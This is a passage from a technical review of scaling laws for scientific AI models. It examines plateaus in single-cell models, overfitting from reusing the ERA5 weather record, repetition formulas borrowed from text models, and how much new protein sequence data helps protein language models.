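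If extra cells stop helping a small model, then under the same law they won't help a large one either. A larger model would have a lower loss, but it wouldn't make collecting more cells more useful. For more data to help only a larger model, the law would need another term in which N and D interact. The formula fits the grid well without such a term, so the study gives little evidence of a capacity bottleneck in this strict sense.

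The reported plateaus also come too early for model size to explain them, even by the threshold that Sharipov and colleagues use, the point where the data penalty drops below the model penalty. In their fit, a model with 10.5 million parameters reaches that point at about 600 million cells. The Geneformer that Chen, Schmidt and Henao retrained is about that size, but its accuracy leveled off at about one million cells. The entire collection of DenAdel and colleagues has 22.2 million cells, fewer than the 32 million at which the smallest model in the table reaches that point.

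These comparisons are rough because other architectures would have different coefficients and the studies count cells differently. The plateau studies count distinct cells, while Sharipov and colleagues count cells processed, so 30 passes through a million cells count as 30 million. This difference in counting may explain much of the disagreement.

Sharipov and colleagues trained on a pool of about 160 million distinct cells, and most of their runs made at most one pass through it. As in the single-pass runs of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, the exponent of 0.57 therefore combines the effect of new cells with that of longer training. One held-out run helps to separate the two effects, because its model, with 20.5 million parameters, processed 1.01 billion cells, more than six times the size of the pool. If repeated cells did not help, its loss should have stayed near 3.01, the formula's prediction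 for 160 million cells. It fell to 2.95, slightly lower than the formula predicts for a billion new cells.

Repeated cells were therefore about as good as new ones, at least for that model and up to six passes. Sharipov and colleagues interpret their exponent as the benefit of more data, but this run suggests that much of that benefit comes from longer training. That would be consistent with the plateau studies, because loss could keep falling with more training even if adding distinct cells hardly helped beyond some modest number.

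The grid can't test the diversity explanation, because the researchers kept the mixture of tissues, studies and cell types the same as D grew. In a separate test, they sampled every cell type equally instead of in proportion to its number of cells. The model then trained repeatedly on the few cells of the rare types and memorized them. Its loss on held-out cells leveled off at about 3.54 and later rose to 3.61, while the training loss kept falling. Sampling rare cells more often seems to be a poor substitute for measuring more of them.

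The largest model in the grid also has only 83.9 million parameters, compared with billions for X-Cell. Sharipov and colleagues say that the exponents could change at larger scales. If they stayed the same, the model penalty at 1.6 billion parameters would be below 0.001 nats, so making the model larger would barely reduce the loss. The plateau in X-Cell is consistent with this, although its data and training task are different.

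### Pretraining loss and biological tasks

Sharipov and colleagues limit their conclusion to the pretraining loss, while most reported plateaus are in downstream tasks. They accept that both findings could be correct if the diversity of the data limits performance on the tasks. Their evidence that a lower loss makes the model more useful comes from ten checkpoints of a single 4.43-million-parameter model. As its loss fell from 3.61 to 3.09, the correlation between the average gene profiles of generated cells and real cells of the same type rose from 0.947 to 0.960, close to the 0.964 measured for real cells after the same compression.

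The improvement was steady but small. Under the 95 percent rule, the correlation would count as saturated at the first checkpoint, even though the loss later fell by another half a nat. A downstream plateau may therefore only mean that the score has little room to rise. An average profile is also easy to match, because a model doesn't have to reproduce how individual cells differ.

The same runs produced a more worrying result for predicting perturbations. Sharipov and colleagues tracked the loss on a perturbation benchmark's control cells, which had no altered genes. The loss fell sharply during the first few hundred steps, then rose for the rest of training and ended higher than it began. This happened at every model size and amount of data, even as the ordinary validation loss kept falling. The researchers suspect that the model adapted to the broad mixture of tissues in its training data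 at the expense of the benchmark's narrow set of cell lines. If they are right, more of the same data makes the model worse for this purpose, and a larger model doesn't help.

How much pretraining helps also depends on the task. *Evaluating the learnability of single-cell large language models on multiple tasks* reports that pretraining helped Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT, substantially in identifying cell types but little in predicting perturbations. In *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, pretrained models used without further training rarely beat a standard method that compresses the 2,000 most variable genes with principal component analysis, a linear technique that needs no pretraining. The pretrained models did help when there was only one labeled cell of each type. When a linear method already does well on a test, the test may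 explain a plateau better than the data or the model does.

Measurement noise could also cause a plateau. Gowri and colleagues calculated how many RNA molecules per cell a model needs to reach 90 percent of the information it could get from perfect measurements. On three of their four tasks, scVI needed more molecules per cell than the existing datasets contain, so deeper sequencing of each cell should improve it. Geneformer was already close to its maximum on all four tasks, but that maximum was lower than scVI's. Whether a dataset is too noisy therefore depends on the model.

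The evidence favors redundant data as the main reason performance plateaus as cells are added, with noise and easy tests contributing in some cases. Sharipov and colleagues show that small models have a higher loss, but nobody has shown that small models are the reason extra cells stop helping.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary model size, the number of distinct cells and the number of contexts independently, while having every model process the same total number of cells. Researchers would also have to tune the learning rate for each model size and test every model on the same held-out contexts, using downstream tasks on which scores could still improve.

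The explanations predict different results. If small models can't use more cells, going from one million to 100 million distinct cells should help a large model much more than a small one. If the extra cells are redundant, that increase should help little at any model size, but spreading the same number of cells over more contexts should help. If noise is the limit, neither change should help much, but sequencing the same cells more deeply should help.

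Much of this work needs no new measurements. The 200 million cells that Sharipov and colleagues used came in 23,846 files. A researcher could compare models trained on 10 million cells from about 1,200 complete files with models trained on the same number drawn from every file, a few hundred from each. For Geneformer, part of the grid of model and data sizes already exists. Chen, Schmidt and Henao trained models of several sizes on 30 million cells and found that increasing the size helped mainly when the starting model was very small. Training the same sizes on one million cells would show whether the benefit of the other 29 million grows with model size.

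## What happens when a finite weather record is reused?

In the single-cell experiment of Sharipov and colleagues, a model trained on its data six times did about as well as the fitted law predicted for new cells. Biologists can usually measure more cells, so they rarely need to know how many times data can be reused. Weather forecasters do need to know, because most AI weather models learn from a single reconstruction of the atmosphere, called ERA5, and new weather data accumulates only in real time.

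ERA5 is a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Instruments never cover the whole atmosphere at once, so ECMWF combines observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model to produce a complete map. The result is a series of hourly snapshots from 1940 onward (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2026, *From ERA5 to ERA6*). Scaling studies use the years since 1979, which contain about 386,000 snapshots through 2022.

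A snapshot on the usual quarter-degree grid has about a million points. With 71 variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity at several heights, it contains about 74 million numbers. The full record takes up a lot of storage but contains relatively little distinct weather, because each hour closely resembles the one before and another year adds only about 2.6 percent to a 38-year training set. Weather is well suited to testing the effects of repeated data because different groups train on the same record and none of them can get a larger one.

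### One simple network at ten compute budgets

The most thorough study is *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026). It used a Swin Transformer, which divides the map into small patches and exchanges information between patches in the same window. The windows shift between layers, so information gradually spreads across the globe. The model receives one snapshot and predicts the one six hours later. Its loss is the mean squared error after each variable is scaled by its normal variation.

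They trained 15 sizes of this network, from 0.7 to 457 million parameters, on the years 1979 to 2016, and compared them at ten budgets between 6×10^16 and 6×10^19 FLOPs. Each size needed only one long run at a constant learning rate. To measure the loss at each budget, they lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 5 percent of the steps, then returned to the point before the drop and continued training toward the next budget. This avoids the problem in the early text experiments, where losses measured mid-run were too high.

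As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.584 and the best number of samples as C^0.431, while the loss fell as C^−0.217. With ten times the compute, the best model is 3.8 times as large, trains on 2.7 times as many samples and has a 39 percent lower loss. This split favors parameters slightly more than the one Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. A 204-million-parameter model trained with 6×10^19 FLOPs roughly matched GraphCast, a leading Google DeepMind model whose training took an estimated 10^21 FLOPs.

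The improvement was uneven across variables. The loss for air pressure and geopotential (which describes the height of pressure surfaces) fell with exponents of 0.39 to 0.43, compared with about 0.25 for wind and temperature and 0.2 for moisture. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that moisture is harder because it varies over short distances, but did not test this.

The number of samples includes repeats, and at the largest budgets the best runs passed through the record two or three times. Subramanian and colleagues could not avoid this, because runs of less than one epoch gave too few complete U-shaped curves to locate the best model size. The exponent of 0.431 therefore describes how long to train on this record, not the value of new weather data.

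### Two larger runs that missed their projected loss

The researchers then used the fitted curves to plan two larger runs, and both performed worse than projected. One model had 385 million parameters and trained for about six epochs, with five times the largest budget used to fit the curves. The other had 1.24 billion parameters and trained for about 14 epochs, with 37.5 times that budget.

Based on the fitted exponent, the larger run should have ended with a loss 54 percent below the best loss at 6×10^19 FLOPs. A near-optimal model at half that budget had a loss of 0.0068, so the larger run should have reached about 0.003. Instead, the validation loss leveled off at around 0.005 in both runs, and the larger run used 7.5 times the compute of the smaller one with almost no improvement.

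The best evidence for overfitting is the gap between training and validation loss. The two stayed close together in the smaller runs. In the larger runs, the training loss fell nearly to the projected value, while the validation loss, measured on the held-out year 2017, flattened. The models weren't too small, since they had enough capacity to fit their training data closely.

Subramanian and colleagues also retrained the 1.24-billion-parameter model with stronger regularization, which discourages memorization. They randomly switched off a tenth of the network's internal signals and pulled its parameters harder toward zero (weight decay). The gap narrowed, but the validation loss leveled off near 0.006, slightly worse than before, and they stopped the run early. They consider the finite record the most likely cause, though they can't rule out that better training settings would help. The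 original run took more than three days on 64 graphics processors, so trying many settings was impractical.

The projection also assumed that the loss has no floor. A floor could explain part of the shortfall. The gap doesn't rule one out, because a model that memorizes its data can push its training loss below the floor.

Model size may matter as much as the number of passes. GraphCast, with only 37 million parameters, processed about 9.6 million samples in its main training phase, more than twice as many as the 1.24-billion-parameter model, and it still forecasts well. The comparison is loose because the two architectures are very different, but it suggests that a small model can be trained with an amount of repetition that would make a large one overfit.

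### Five published models under the same conditions

In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five existing model designs on ERA5, each at several sizes. The loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.51 for Aurora, 0.46 for AIFS, 0.43 for Pangu, 0.36 for GraphCast and 0.34 for SFNO. Ten times the data therefore divides the loss by 3.2 for Aurora and by 2.2 for SFNO. The curves cross, as they do for the networks for molecules, with GraphCast having the lowest loss after 30 terabytes and Aurora after 100.

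These exponents are easy to misread because D is again the amount of data processed. The table compares the two studies, with snapshot counts calculated from the years and intervals used.

| | Subramanian and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training snapshots | about 333,000 (hourly, 1979–2016) | about 61,000 (six-hourly, 1979–2020) |
| What D counts | samples processed, repeats included | terabytes processed, repeats included |
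| Largest budget in the fit | 6×10^19 FLOPs | about 10^18 FLOPs |
| Learning rate | constant, then lowered to zero | constant |
| Better shape at similar size | slightly deeper | wider |

Subramanian and colleagues describe the training in Yu and colleagues' study as shorter than one epoch, so repeated data probably had little effect on it. But Yu and colleagues measured loss at successive points in a run, without lowering the learning rate first. Their exponents therefore describe how quickly each design learns during training, and Aurora's exponent of 0.51 doesn't mean that a record ten times as long would divide its final loss by 3.2.

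Larger Pangu models did only a little better than smaller ones after 15 terabytes of data, and the benefit was clearer after 30 terabytes. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a threshold in the amount of data needed before extra parameters help much. The pattern resembles the interaction between N and D that was missing from the single-cell results, but the ordinary two-term law, which adds a model penalty to a data penalty, can also produce it. Suppose a larger model cuts the model penalty from 4 units to 2. If the data penalty is 16, the total falls from 20 to 18, or by 10 percent. If more training reduces the data penalty to 6, the total falls from 10 to 8, or by 20 percent. The exponent for N looks larger in the second case even though the extra parameters removed the same two units. The Pangu models also differed in size by a factor of only three.

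Yu and colleagues recommend spending compute on longer training rather than larger models, while Subramanian and colleagues found that model size should grow slightly faster than the number of samples. Much of the difference probably comes from the model sizes each study started with. The Swin Transformer's fitted curve puts the best model size for 10^18 FLOPs at about 14 million parameters. The Aurora models had 10 to 365 million parameters and the Pangu models 259 to 798 million, so most of them were probably too large for their budgets. Longer training is the right advice for such models. The equal-compute curves for Aurora, GraphCast and AIFS mostly covered only models that had trained too little, so it is hard to tell how the best size grows with compute.

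### Wide or deep networks

A network's width is how many numbers it uses to describe each location, and its depth is how many layers it has. Yu and colleagues found that wider networks did better than deeper ones with about the same number of parameters in all five designs. GraphCast and SFNO worked well even with a single main layer. The researchers conclude that predicting the weather six hours ahead may be close to a linear problem, for which many layers add little.

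Subramanian and colleagues found little difference between wider and deeper networks, with a slight advantage for depth. At roughly equal compute, a network with width 768 and 22 layers had a loss of 0.0074, compared with 0.0075 for width 1,024 and 12 layers. The extremes did worse, with losses of 0.0077 for width 512 and 48 layers and 0.0086 for width 1,536 and 5 layers.

The results may not conflict, because they mostly cover different widths. The narrower networks that Yu and colleagues compared were often only 128 wide. In the Swin Transformer, a patch of 16 grid points with 71 variables contains 1,136 numbers, and compressing them to 128 loses much of the detail before the network's layers can use it. Widening the network would then help more than adding layers. Once the network is wide enough, extra depth may become more useful. Subramanian and colleagues propose a similar explanation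 but did not test it separately from the effects of their larger budgets and simpler architecture.

### Forecasts ten days ahead

The model forecasts six hours at a time. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own prediction as input and repeats the step, so its errors accumulate. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) measured the errors of the same family of Swin Transformers up to 240 hours ahead, on weather from 2018 to 2022, and fitted a separate power law at each forecast length.

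More compute helped less as the forecasts got longer. The exponent for compute was largest in magnitude at short range and moved toward zero over the ten days, as expected in a chaotic system, where small errors grow. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted the average error almost perfectly at six hours, worst at about 190 to 200 hours, and somewhat better again at 240. The line was nearly flat by then, so the better fit does not mean that compute helped more.

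The average error also hides large differences between variables. For forecasts more than about 180 hours ahead, the amount of training data no longer predicted the error in low-level north–south wind. The relation between compute and error also broke down for some measures of humidity, temperature and geopotential. Kiefer and colleagues warn that a scaling law for the average error can look excellent even when many variables don't follow it. The exponent for the six-hour loss is not much use to a wind-farm operator who wants a forecast for next week.

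A forecast with lower long-range error isn't always more useful. When a storm's future position is uncertain, a model can reduce its squared error by predicting a blurred storm. Subramanian and colleagues found that training on four consecutive steps in the final phase lowered the long-range error but removed fine detail. A different loss function preserved the detail and left the error about the same.

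### A formula for repeated data

The usual way to estimate the value of repetition comes from text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that, at a fixed compute budget, up to four epochs on the same text gave almost the same loss as new text. Further repetition was worth less and less. They replaced D in the two-term law with an amount of effective data:

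D_eff = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct items, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is small, D_eff is close to U(1 + R), so a repeated item is worth nearly as much as a new one. As R grows, D_eff approaches an upper limit of U(1 + R*).

The 1.24-billion-parameter weather model made about 14 passes through 333,000 snapshots, so R is 13. With R* = 14, e^(−13/14) is 0.395, and the formula gives 333,000 × (1 + 14 × 0.605), or about 3.2 million effective snapshots. The model processed 4.7 million, so by this estimate about a third of its training was wasted.

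That value of R* comes from one set of text experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to several such sets and obtained 7.8 for web text with ordinary training, 14.0 for the same text with strong weight decay, and 23.8 for the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. The table shows how many passes' worth of new data each value implies.

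| Passes made | R* = 7.8 | R* = 14.0 | R* = 23.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Unlimited | 8.8 | 15.0 | 24.8 |

The choice of R* hardly matters for four passes but matters a great deal for 14. Even the lowest value, 7.8, doesn't seem to explain the weather result. With that value and Aurora's data exponent of 0.51, repetition would raise the loss by at most about 40 percent compared with all-new data, but the weather model's loss was well over 50 percent higher than its projection. This rough comparison suggests that repetition did more harm than the formula predicts.

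### When another pass makes a model worse

The formula has a basic limitation: more repetition can never increase the predicted loss. Lovelace and colleagues trained language models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and found that the loss often did rise, especially for large models with little text. They proposed counting repeated items in full and adding a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

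L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P·R·N/U

P is a fitted constant. The third term falls with every pass, while the last one rises with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the distinct data. At some point, another pass raises the loss. With the constants fitted to web text, a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens reaches its lowest loss after about eight passes, and a model four times as large reaches its lowest loss after about three.

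Like the older formula, this version has one fitted constant for repetition, but it explains 95 percent of the variation in loss among repeated runs, while the older formula explains 58 percent. A fuller version with four constants explains 99 percent. In that version, the damage grows faster than the number of repeats.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested the model size and number of epochs implied by each formula. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10^19 FLOPs, the older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. When data are scarce, extra compute may therefore be better used to train a larger model for fewer epochs. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70 percent, but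 it raised the loss of models trained on each token only once.

The revised formula describes the weather runs better in one respect, because it predicts that a large model with many repeats should overfit most. But its constants were fitted to text, and it isn't clear how to apply them to weather data. If each of the 64,800 patches in a snapshot counts as one token, ERA5 has about 22 billion distinct tokens, N/U is only 0.06 for the 1.24-billion-parameter model, and the penalty after 14 passes is a negligible 0.02. If each snapshot counts as one token, N/U is about 3,700 and the penalty is over 1,000, which is far too large for a loss. The right count must lie somewhere in between, because neighboring patches largely repeat each other. P would also need a new value, because the weather loss is a squared error rather than a cross-entropy.

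There is also no universal limit on the number of passes. Small atomic models kept improving through 100 passes when the researchers rotated the molecules or built rotational symmetry into the network. Fewer such methods are available for weather, because mountains, coastlines and the Earth's rotation make one place different from another. Strong weight decay is an obvious thing to try. The regularized weather run used 0.1, which Lovelace and colleagues treat as the ordinary setting for text, while their strong setting was 1.0.

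### Would other data add new weather?

*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, describes ECMWF's replacement for ERA5. ERA6 has a grid spacing of 14 kilometers instead of 31, which gives about five times as many points per snapshot. ECMWF expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onward, toward the end of 2027.

ERA6 will contain better information about the same storms. When Storm Egon reached France in January 2017, the strongest gust recorded was 40.6 meters per second, compared with 32.7 in ERA5 and 38.7 in ERA6. For small-scale weather, the added detail could work like new data, since a single snapshot contains many showers and gusts in different places. For large weather systems, it adds almost no new cases. A better description of each hour might instead lower the floor, as richer descriptions of each particle did for jets. Subramanian and colleagues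 suspect that resolution limits their models too, but leave the question to later work.

Older years would add new weather. ERA5 goes back to 1940, so including 1940 to 1978 would roughly double the 38-year training set. But there were fewer observations then, so ERA5's reconstruction of those years depends more on the physics-based model. ERA6 should improve some of these years, because ECMWF is adding recovered satellite data from as early as 1969.

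Climate simulations could supply thousands of years of simulated weather, which would probably reduce memorization because a model could see each simulated day only once. But the model would also learn the simulator's mistakes, such as storms that form too often in the wrong place, and would need real data to correct them. Neither scaling study tested this, so there is no scaling exponent for simulated weather. Subramanian and colleagues call for more varied data from across the Earth sciences to get around the limits of a single record.

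The ERA5 reanalysis leaves out some measurements, including satellite data that its system could not use, and blends the rest with a physics-based forecast. A model trained directly on raw satellite, balloon and buoy readings could learn from information that ERA5 discards, but it would also have to handle gaps, changing instruments and measurement errors that ECMWF has already dealt with. These readings cover the same past hours as ERA5, so they would add information about each day but would not lengthen the record.

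Researchers could estimate the value of additional years using ERA5 alone. They would train the same model on 10, 20 and 38 years, with the same total number of samples. If training on 20 years worked nearly as well as training on 38, another 20 years of similar weather would probably add little. If the loss kept falling as the record got longer, older years and simulations would be worth adding. Comparing hourly with six-hourly snapshots from the same years would also show how much of the record is redundant.

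## Do new protein sequences keep the loss falling?

Biologists can use metagenomic sequencing to find new proteins from unidentified microbes in almost any sample of soil or seawater, whereas new weather data accumulates only as time passes. Proteins are therefore a good test of whether new data can restart improvement after a plateau.

Most protein models are trained on UniRef, a public database that comes in three versions. UniRef100 merges only identical sequences and their fragments. UniRef90 keeps one representative of each group of sequences that are at least 90 percent identical, and UniRef50 does the same at 50 percent.

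### When UniRef50 ran out

In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024), Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. They began with a version of UniRef50 of 54 million proteins, or about 15 billion amino acids. Models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters each processed 200 billion amino acids, about 13 passes through the data. The test set included 3,000 newer proteins with no detectable similarity to older ones.

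The larger model brought diminishing returns when trained to predict the next amino acid, but it overfitted badly when trained to fill in hidden ones (masked prediction). A masked model uses the sequence on both sides of the gap, which probably helps it memorize faster. Cheng and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the repeats, and the 3-billion-parameter masked model overfitted with all of them. Lovelace and colleagues found that repetition also harms large text models the most.

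Cheng and colleagues then assembled 939 million proteins with 194 billion amino acids, 72 percent of them from ColabFoldDB, a largely metagenomic database. When trained for roughly one pass through this collection, the 3-billion-parameter models no longer overfitted and predicted unfamiliar proteins much better.

New sequences clearly helped more than a thirteenth pass through the old ones. But the new collection had 13 times as many amino acids and also a different kind of protein, so this comparison can't show which mattered. In a smaller experiment in the same study, Cheng and colleagues trained one 85-million-parameter model on UniRef90 and another on ColabFoldDB, using 50 billion amino acids each, so neither model trained on repeated data. The two did about equally well at predicting which amino acids touch and how a protein folds. Metagenomic proteins were thus about as useful as UniRef's,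 and the improvement from the new collection probably came from having more distinct sequences. An 85-million-parameter model may be too small to benefit from extra variety, though.

Some repetition did little harm even with the larger collection. A 2.8-billion-parameter model that made about five passes through it had a perplexity of 10.33 on unfamiliar proteins, compared with 10.21 for a 10.7-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute for only 1.4 passes. The smaller model takes much less compute to run, so a laboratory might well prefer it.

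### The protein law beside the law for text

Cheng and colleagues compared about 260 models at seven budgets from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs to find the best split of compute. They also fitted the two-term law jointly. The table lists their exponents beside those for text. The compute exponent for text comes from Kaplan and colleagues, and the other text exponents come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Training task | Best model size | Best amount of data | Exponent for C, no floor | Exponents for N and D, joint fit |
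|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next amino acid | C^0.58 | C^0.42 | 0.027 | 0.37 and 0.50 |
| Hidden amino acids | C^0.78 | C^0.23 | 0.034 | 0.04 and 0.10 |
| Next token of text | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 0.050 | 0.34 and 0.28 |

With ten times the compute, the best next-amino-acid model is about four times as large and trains on nearly three times as much data, which is close to the best balance for text. The best masked model is six times as large but trains on only 1.7 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar balance in early work on text, which is usually explained by unfinished learning rate schedules and miscounted embedding parameters. Neither explanation applies here, because every protein run completed its schedule and a vocabulary of about 20 amino acids leaves hardly any embedding parameters to miscount.

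The compute exponent for protein models is about half that for text models. Ten times the compute lowers the next-amino-acid loss by 6 percent, compared with 11 percent for text. Much of that difference comes from the floor, the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. A uniform guess among 20 amino acids has a loss of 3.0 nats, and subtracting the fitted penalties from the fitted loss curve implies a floor of about 2.1, which leaves less than one nat to learn. Ten times the compute shrinks the loss above the floor by a factor of 1.6, slightly more than the 1.4 for text.

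The implied floor is doubtful, because Cheng and colleagues later trained a 7.2-billion-parameter model that reached a validation loss of 1.98. For the masked fit, the same subtraction gives a floor of about zero, which is even less plausible. It would mean that a perfect model could always predict the hidden amino acid, even though evolution often swaps similar ones. The masked fit's small exponents probably result from that missing floor.

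The split also shows how soon each dataset runs out. By the next-amino-acid formula, the 15 billion amino acids of UniRef50 are enough to train without repeating data up to a budget of about 1.5×10^19 FLOPs, and the collection of 194 billion is enough up to about 6×10^21. The 3-billion-parameter model in the repetition experiment used more than 200 times the UniRef50 limit.

Cheng and colleagues tested the recipe with a 10.7-billion-parameter masked model, trained with the same compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. It did better than ESM-2 on six of eight downstream tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. The gains were small, and the new model was trained on more varied data as well as being larger.

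*Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a scaling law fitted to six models, each trained on four passes through UniRef50. The law's exponent can't show how much new proteins would lower the loss, because all six models processed the same number of amino acids and the fitted formula has no loss floor.

### The same model trained on different proteins

A cleaner test is to keep the model's size fixed and change only the source of its data. Yang, Alamdari and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Dayhoff Atlas* with a family of Microsoft models. They combined UniRef with eight metagenomic databases to make GigaRef, which has 3.34 billion proteins, about 16 times as many as UniRef90. They also designed artificial proteins to fit 240,811 computer-generated structures.

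The perplexities and mutation scores in the table come from Microsoft's page for the models, and the laboratory results come from the team. The mutation score is the average correlation on ProteinGym. The last column gives the share of generated proteins that *E. coli* bacteria could produce. A dash marks a missing value.

| Training data | Parameters | Perplexity, UniRef50 | Perplexity, GigaRef | Mutation score | Produced by *E. coli* |
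|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRef50 | 170 million | 11.62 | 11.88 | 0.353 | – |
| UniRef90 | 170 million | 11.52 | 11.85 | 0.354 | 27.6% |
| GigaRef | 170 million | 13.67 | 9.36 | 0.199 | 34.5% |
| UniRef50 and artificial proteins | 170 million | 11.78 | 12.03 | 0.341 | 51.7% |
| UniRef90 | 3 billion | 8.95 | 9.64 | 0.394 | – |

Switching from UniRef90 to GigaRef made the model much better at predicting GigaRef proteins but worse at predicting UniRef50 proteins, so whether the new data lowered the loss depends on the test set. A small model has limited capacity, and training on GigaRef uses most of it for metagenomic proteins. Scores on ProteinGym, which tests predictions of mutation effects, also fell sharply, perhaps because the proteins in ProteinGym have more relatives in UniRef.

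The last row is evidence that UniRef is not exhausted. With no new kind of data, a model 18 times as large cut the perplexity on UniRef50 from 11.52 to 8.95. It also came close to the small GigaRef model on GigaRef's own proteins. Model size was still a serious limit at 170 million parameters.

The ranking changed again in the laboratory, where GigaRef brought a modest gain over UniRef90 and the artificial proteins a large one, even though adding them slightly raised perplexity on natural proteins. The percentages would match 16, 20 and 30 successes out of 58. If the samples were about that small, chance could explain the gain from GigaRef but probably not the gain from artificial proteins. The artificial proteins were designed to fold into definite structures, so training on them may have led the model to generate stable proteins rather than typical ones.

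### Fourteen years of UniRef

UniRef has grown every year. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson compared 14 versions of AMPLIFY, a small protein model, each trained on the UniRef100 release of a different year from 2011 to 2024. They tested the models on 213 ProteinGym experiments, so the study measures usefulness rather than pretraining loss.

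The unsupervised test measured how well the likelihood each model gave a mutant correlated with the mutant's measured effect. Accuracy rose and fell from year to year, and declined steadily between 2018 and 2021 even though the database kept growing. The best year's average correlation was 0.38. Newer data tended to improve predictions for proteins with many known relatives, but predictions for those with few relatives improved less or got worse.

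In the supervised test, the researchers fitted a regression on the models' embeddings to some of the laboratory measurements. Training on 10 percent of the measurements raised the correlation to 0.52, and training on 80 percent raised it to about 0.675. These figures are inflated because a random split can put different mutations at the same position in both the training and test sets. When the researchers put each position in only one of the two sets, more labeled data still helped, but the year of the pretraining data made no consistent difference.

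The clearest improvement was for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. The unsupervised correlation rose from about 0.25 with the oldest data to more than 0.6 with the newest. A regression trained on one laboratory experiment reached about 0.6 with every version of the model, so a single experiment helped about as much as a decade of new sequences. That comparison favors the regression, since the later experiments used to test it measured nearly the same mutations.

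Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation. They reason that accuracy still depends on which sequences each release adds or removes, whereas a saturated model's accuracy should not. This argument is weak because they trained only one model per year, and copies of an earlier protein model that differed only by chance gave quite different likelihoods. A saturated model would also produce a flat, noisy line, which is roughly what the average shows in some years. The beta-lactamase result is better evidence that new data can still help, at least for some proteins.

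The snapshots can't separate volume from variety either. UniRef100 has grown faster than UniRef90 and UniRef50, so the newer entries increasingly resemble older ones.

### The case for curation

Fournier and colleagues introduced AMPLIFY in the 2024 paper *Protein Language Models: Is Scaling Necessary?* They argue that carefully selected, up-to-date data matters more than model size. Public databases contain errors and reflect what biologists chose to sequence, so a bigger model may only learn those flaws more accurately.

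According to *recAMPLIFY* (2026), which builds on AMPLIFY, a 350-million-parameter AMPLIFY model matched or beat the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 on a validation set weighted toward species with complete protein catalogs. The AMPLIFY model was trained on UniRef100, along with a database of antibodies and a set of protein structural domains.

*recAMPLIFY* treats the result as confirmation that the data recipe works, but AMPLIFY also has a newer architecture and newer data than ESM-2. A lower loss is also not enough to show that the recipe works, since ESM-2 did better on downstream tasks once both models had received the same structural training. The yearly snapshots test the claim about current data more directly, because the model design stays the same, and their results only partly support it.

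People who favor curation also disagree about what to remove. According to Cheng and colleagues, the ESM developers used clustered data because a model of about 670 million parameters had a lower perplexity with UniRef50 than with UniRef100. *recAMPLIFY* argues against clustering because a large group of related sequences is evidence about which variants work, so merging the group discards information. It adds that UniRef50 has a higher share of fragments, ambiguous readings and hypothetical proteins. That seems plausible, since clustering keeps a fragment that resembles no other sequence but reduces hundreds of good, related sequences to one.

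Removing near-copies can therefore make a dataset more varied but lower in quality. UniRef50 and UniRef100 differ in volume, variety and quality, so comparing them can't show which of the three matters.

### Billions of proteins and a larger model

ProGen3 combines curation with much larger scale. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes its training data, a curated set of 3.4 billion full-length proteins. Its developers at Profluent adjusted how often each part of the set appeared in training. They then fitted compute-optimal scaling laws for sparse networks, which use only some of their parameters for each amino acid. They used these laws to plan a 46-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids.

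The set contains 1.1 trillion amino acids, according to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025), so the largest model made about 1.4 passes through it on average. If Cheng and colleagues' scaling law holds at that scale, the set is large enough to train models without repeating data at compute budgets up to about 4×10^23 FLOPs, roughly 60 times the limit for their dataset. Profluent therefore avoided most of the repetition that had caused problems for the 3-billion-parameter models.

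Profluent's choice of data is relevant to the debate over curation because the company dropped incomplete sequences and adjusted the mixture but kept many near-copies. Keeping near-copies had lowered the loss in its own filtering tests.

In Profluent's laboratory tests, cells typically produced the generated proteins about as well as natural proteins from the same family, regardless of model size. But the larger models generated a wider range of proteins. Counting only proteins less than 30 percent identical to one another, the 46-billion-parameter model generated 59 percent more than the 3-billion-parameter model and 198 percent more than the 339-million-parameter model.

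This is good evidence that scale helps, though at a slowing rate. The first ninefold increase in parameters raised the count by 87 percent, and the next fifteenfold increase raised it by 59 percent. But the result doesn't show how much the new sequences contributed. To measure that, Profluent would have to train the same large model on a smaller or less varied part of its collection.

### DNA from newly sampled places

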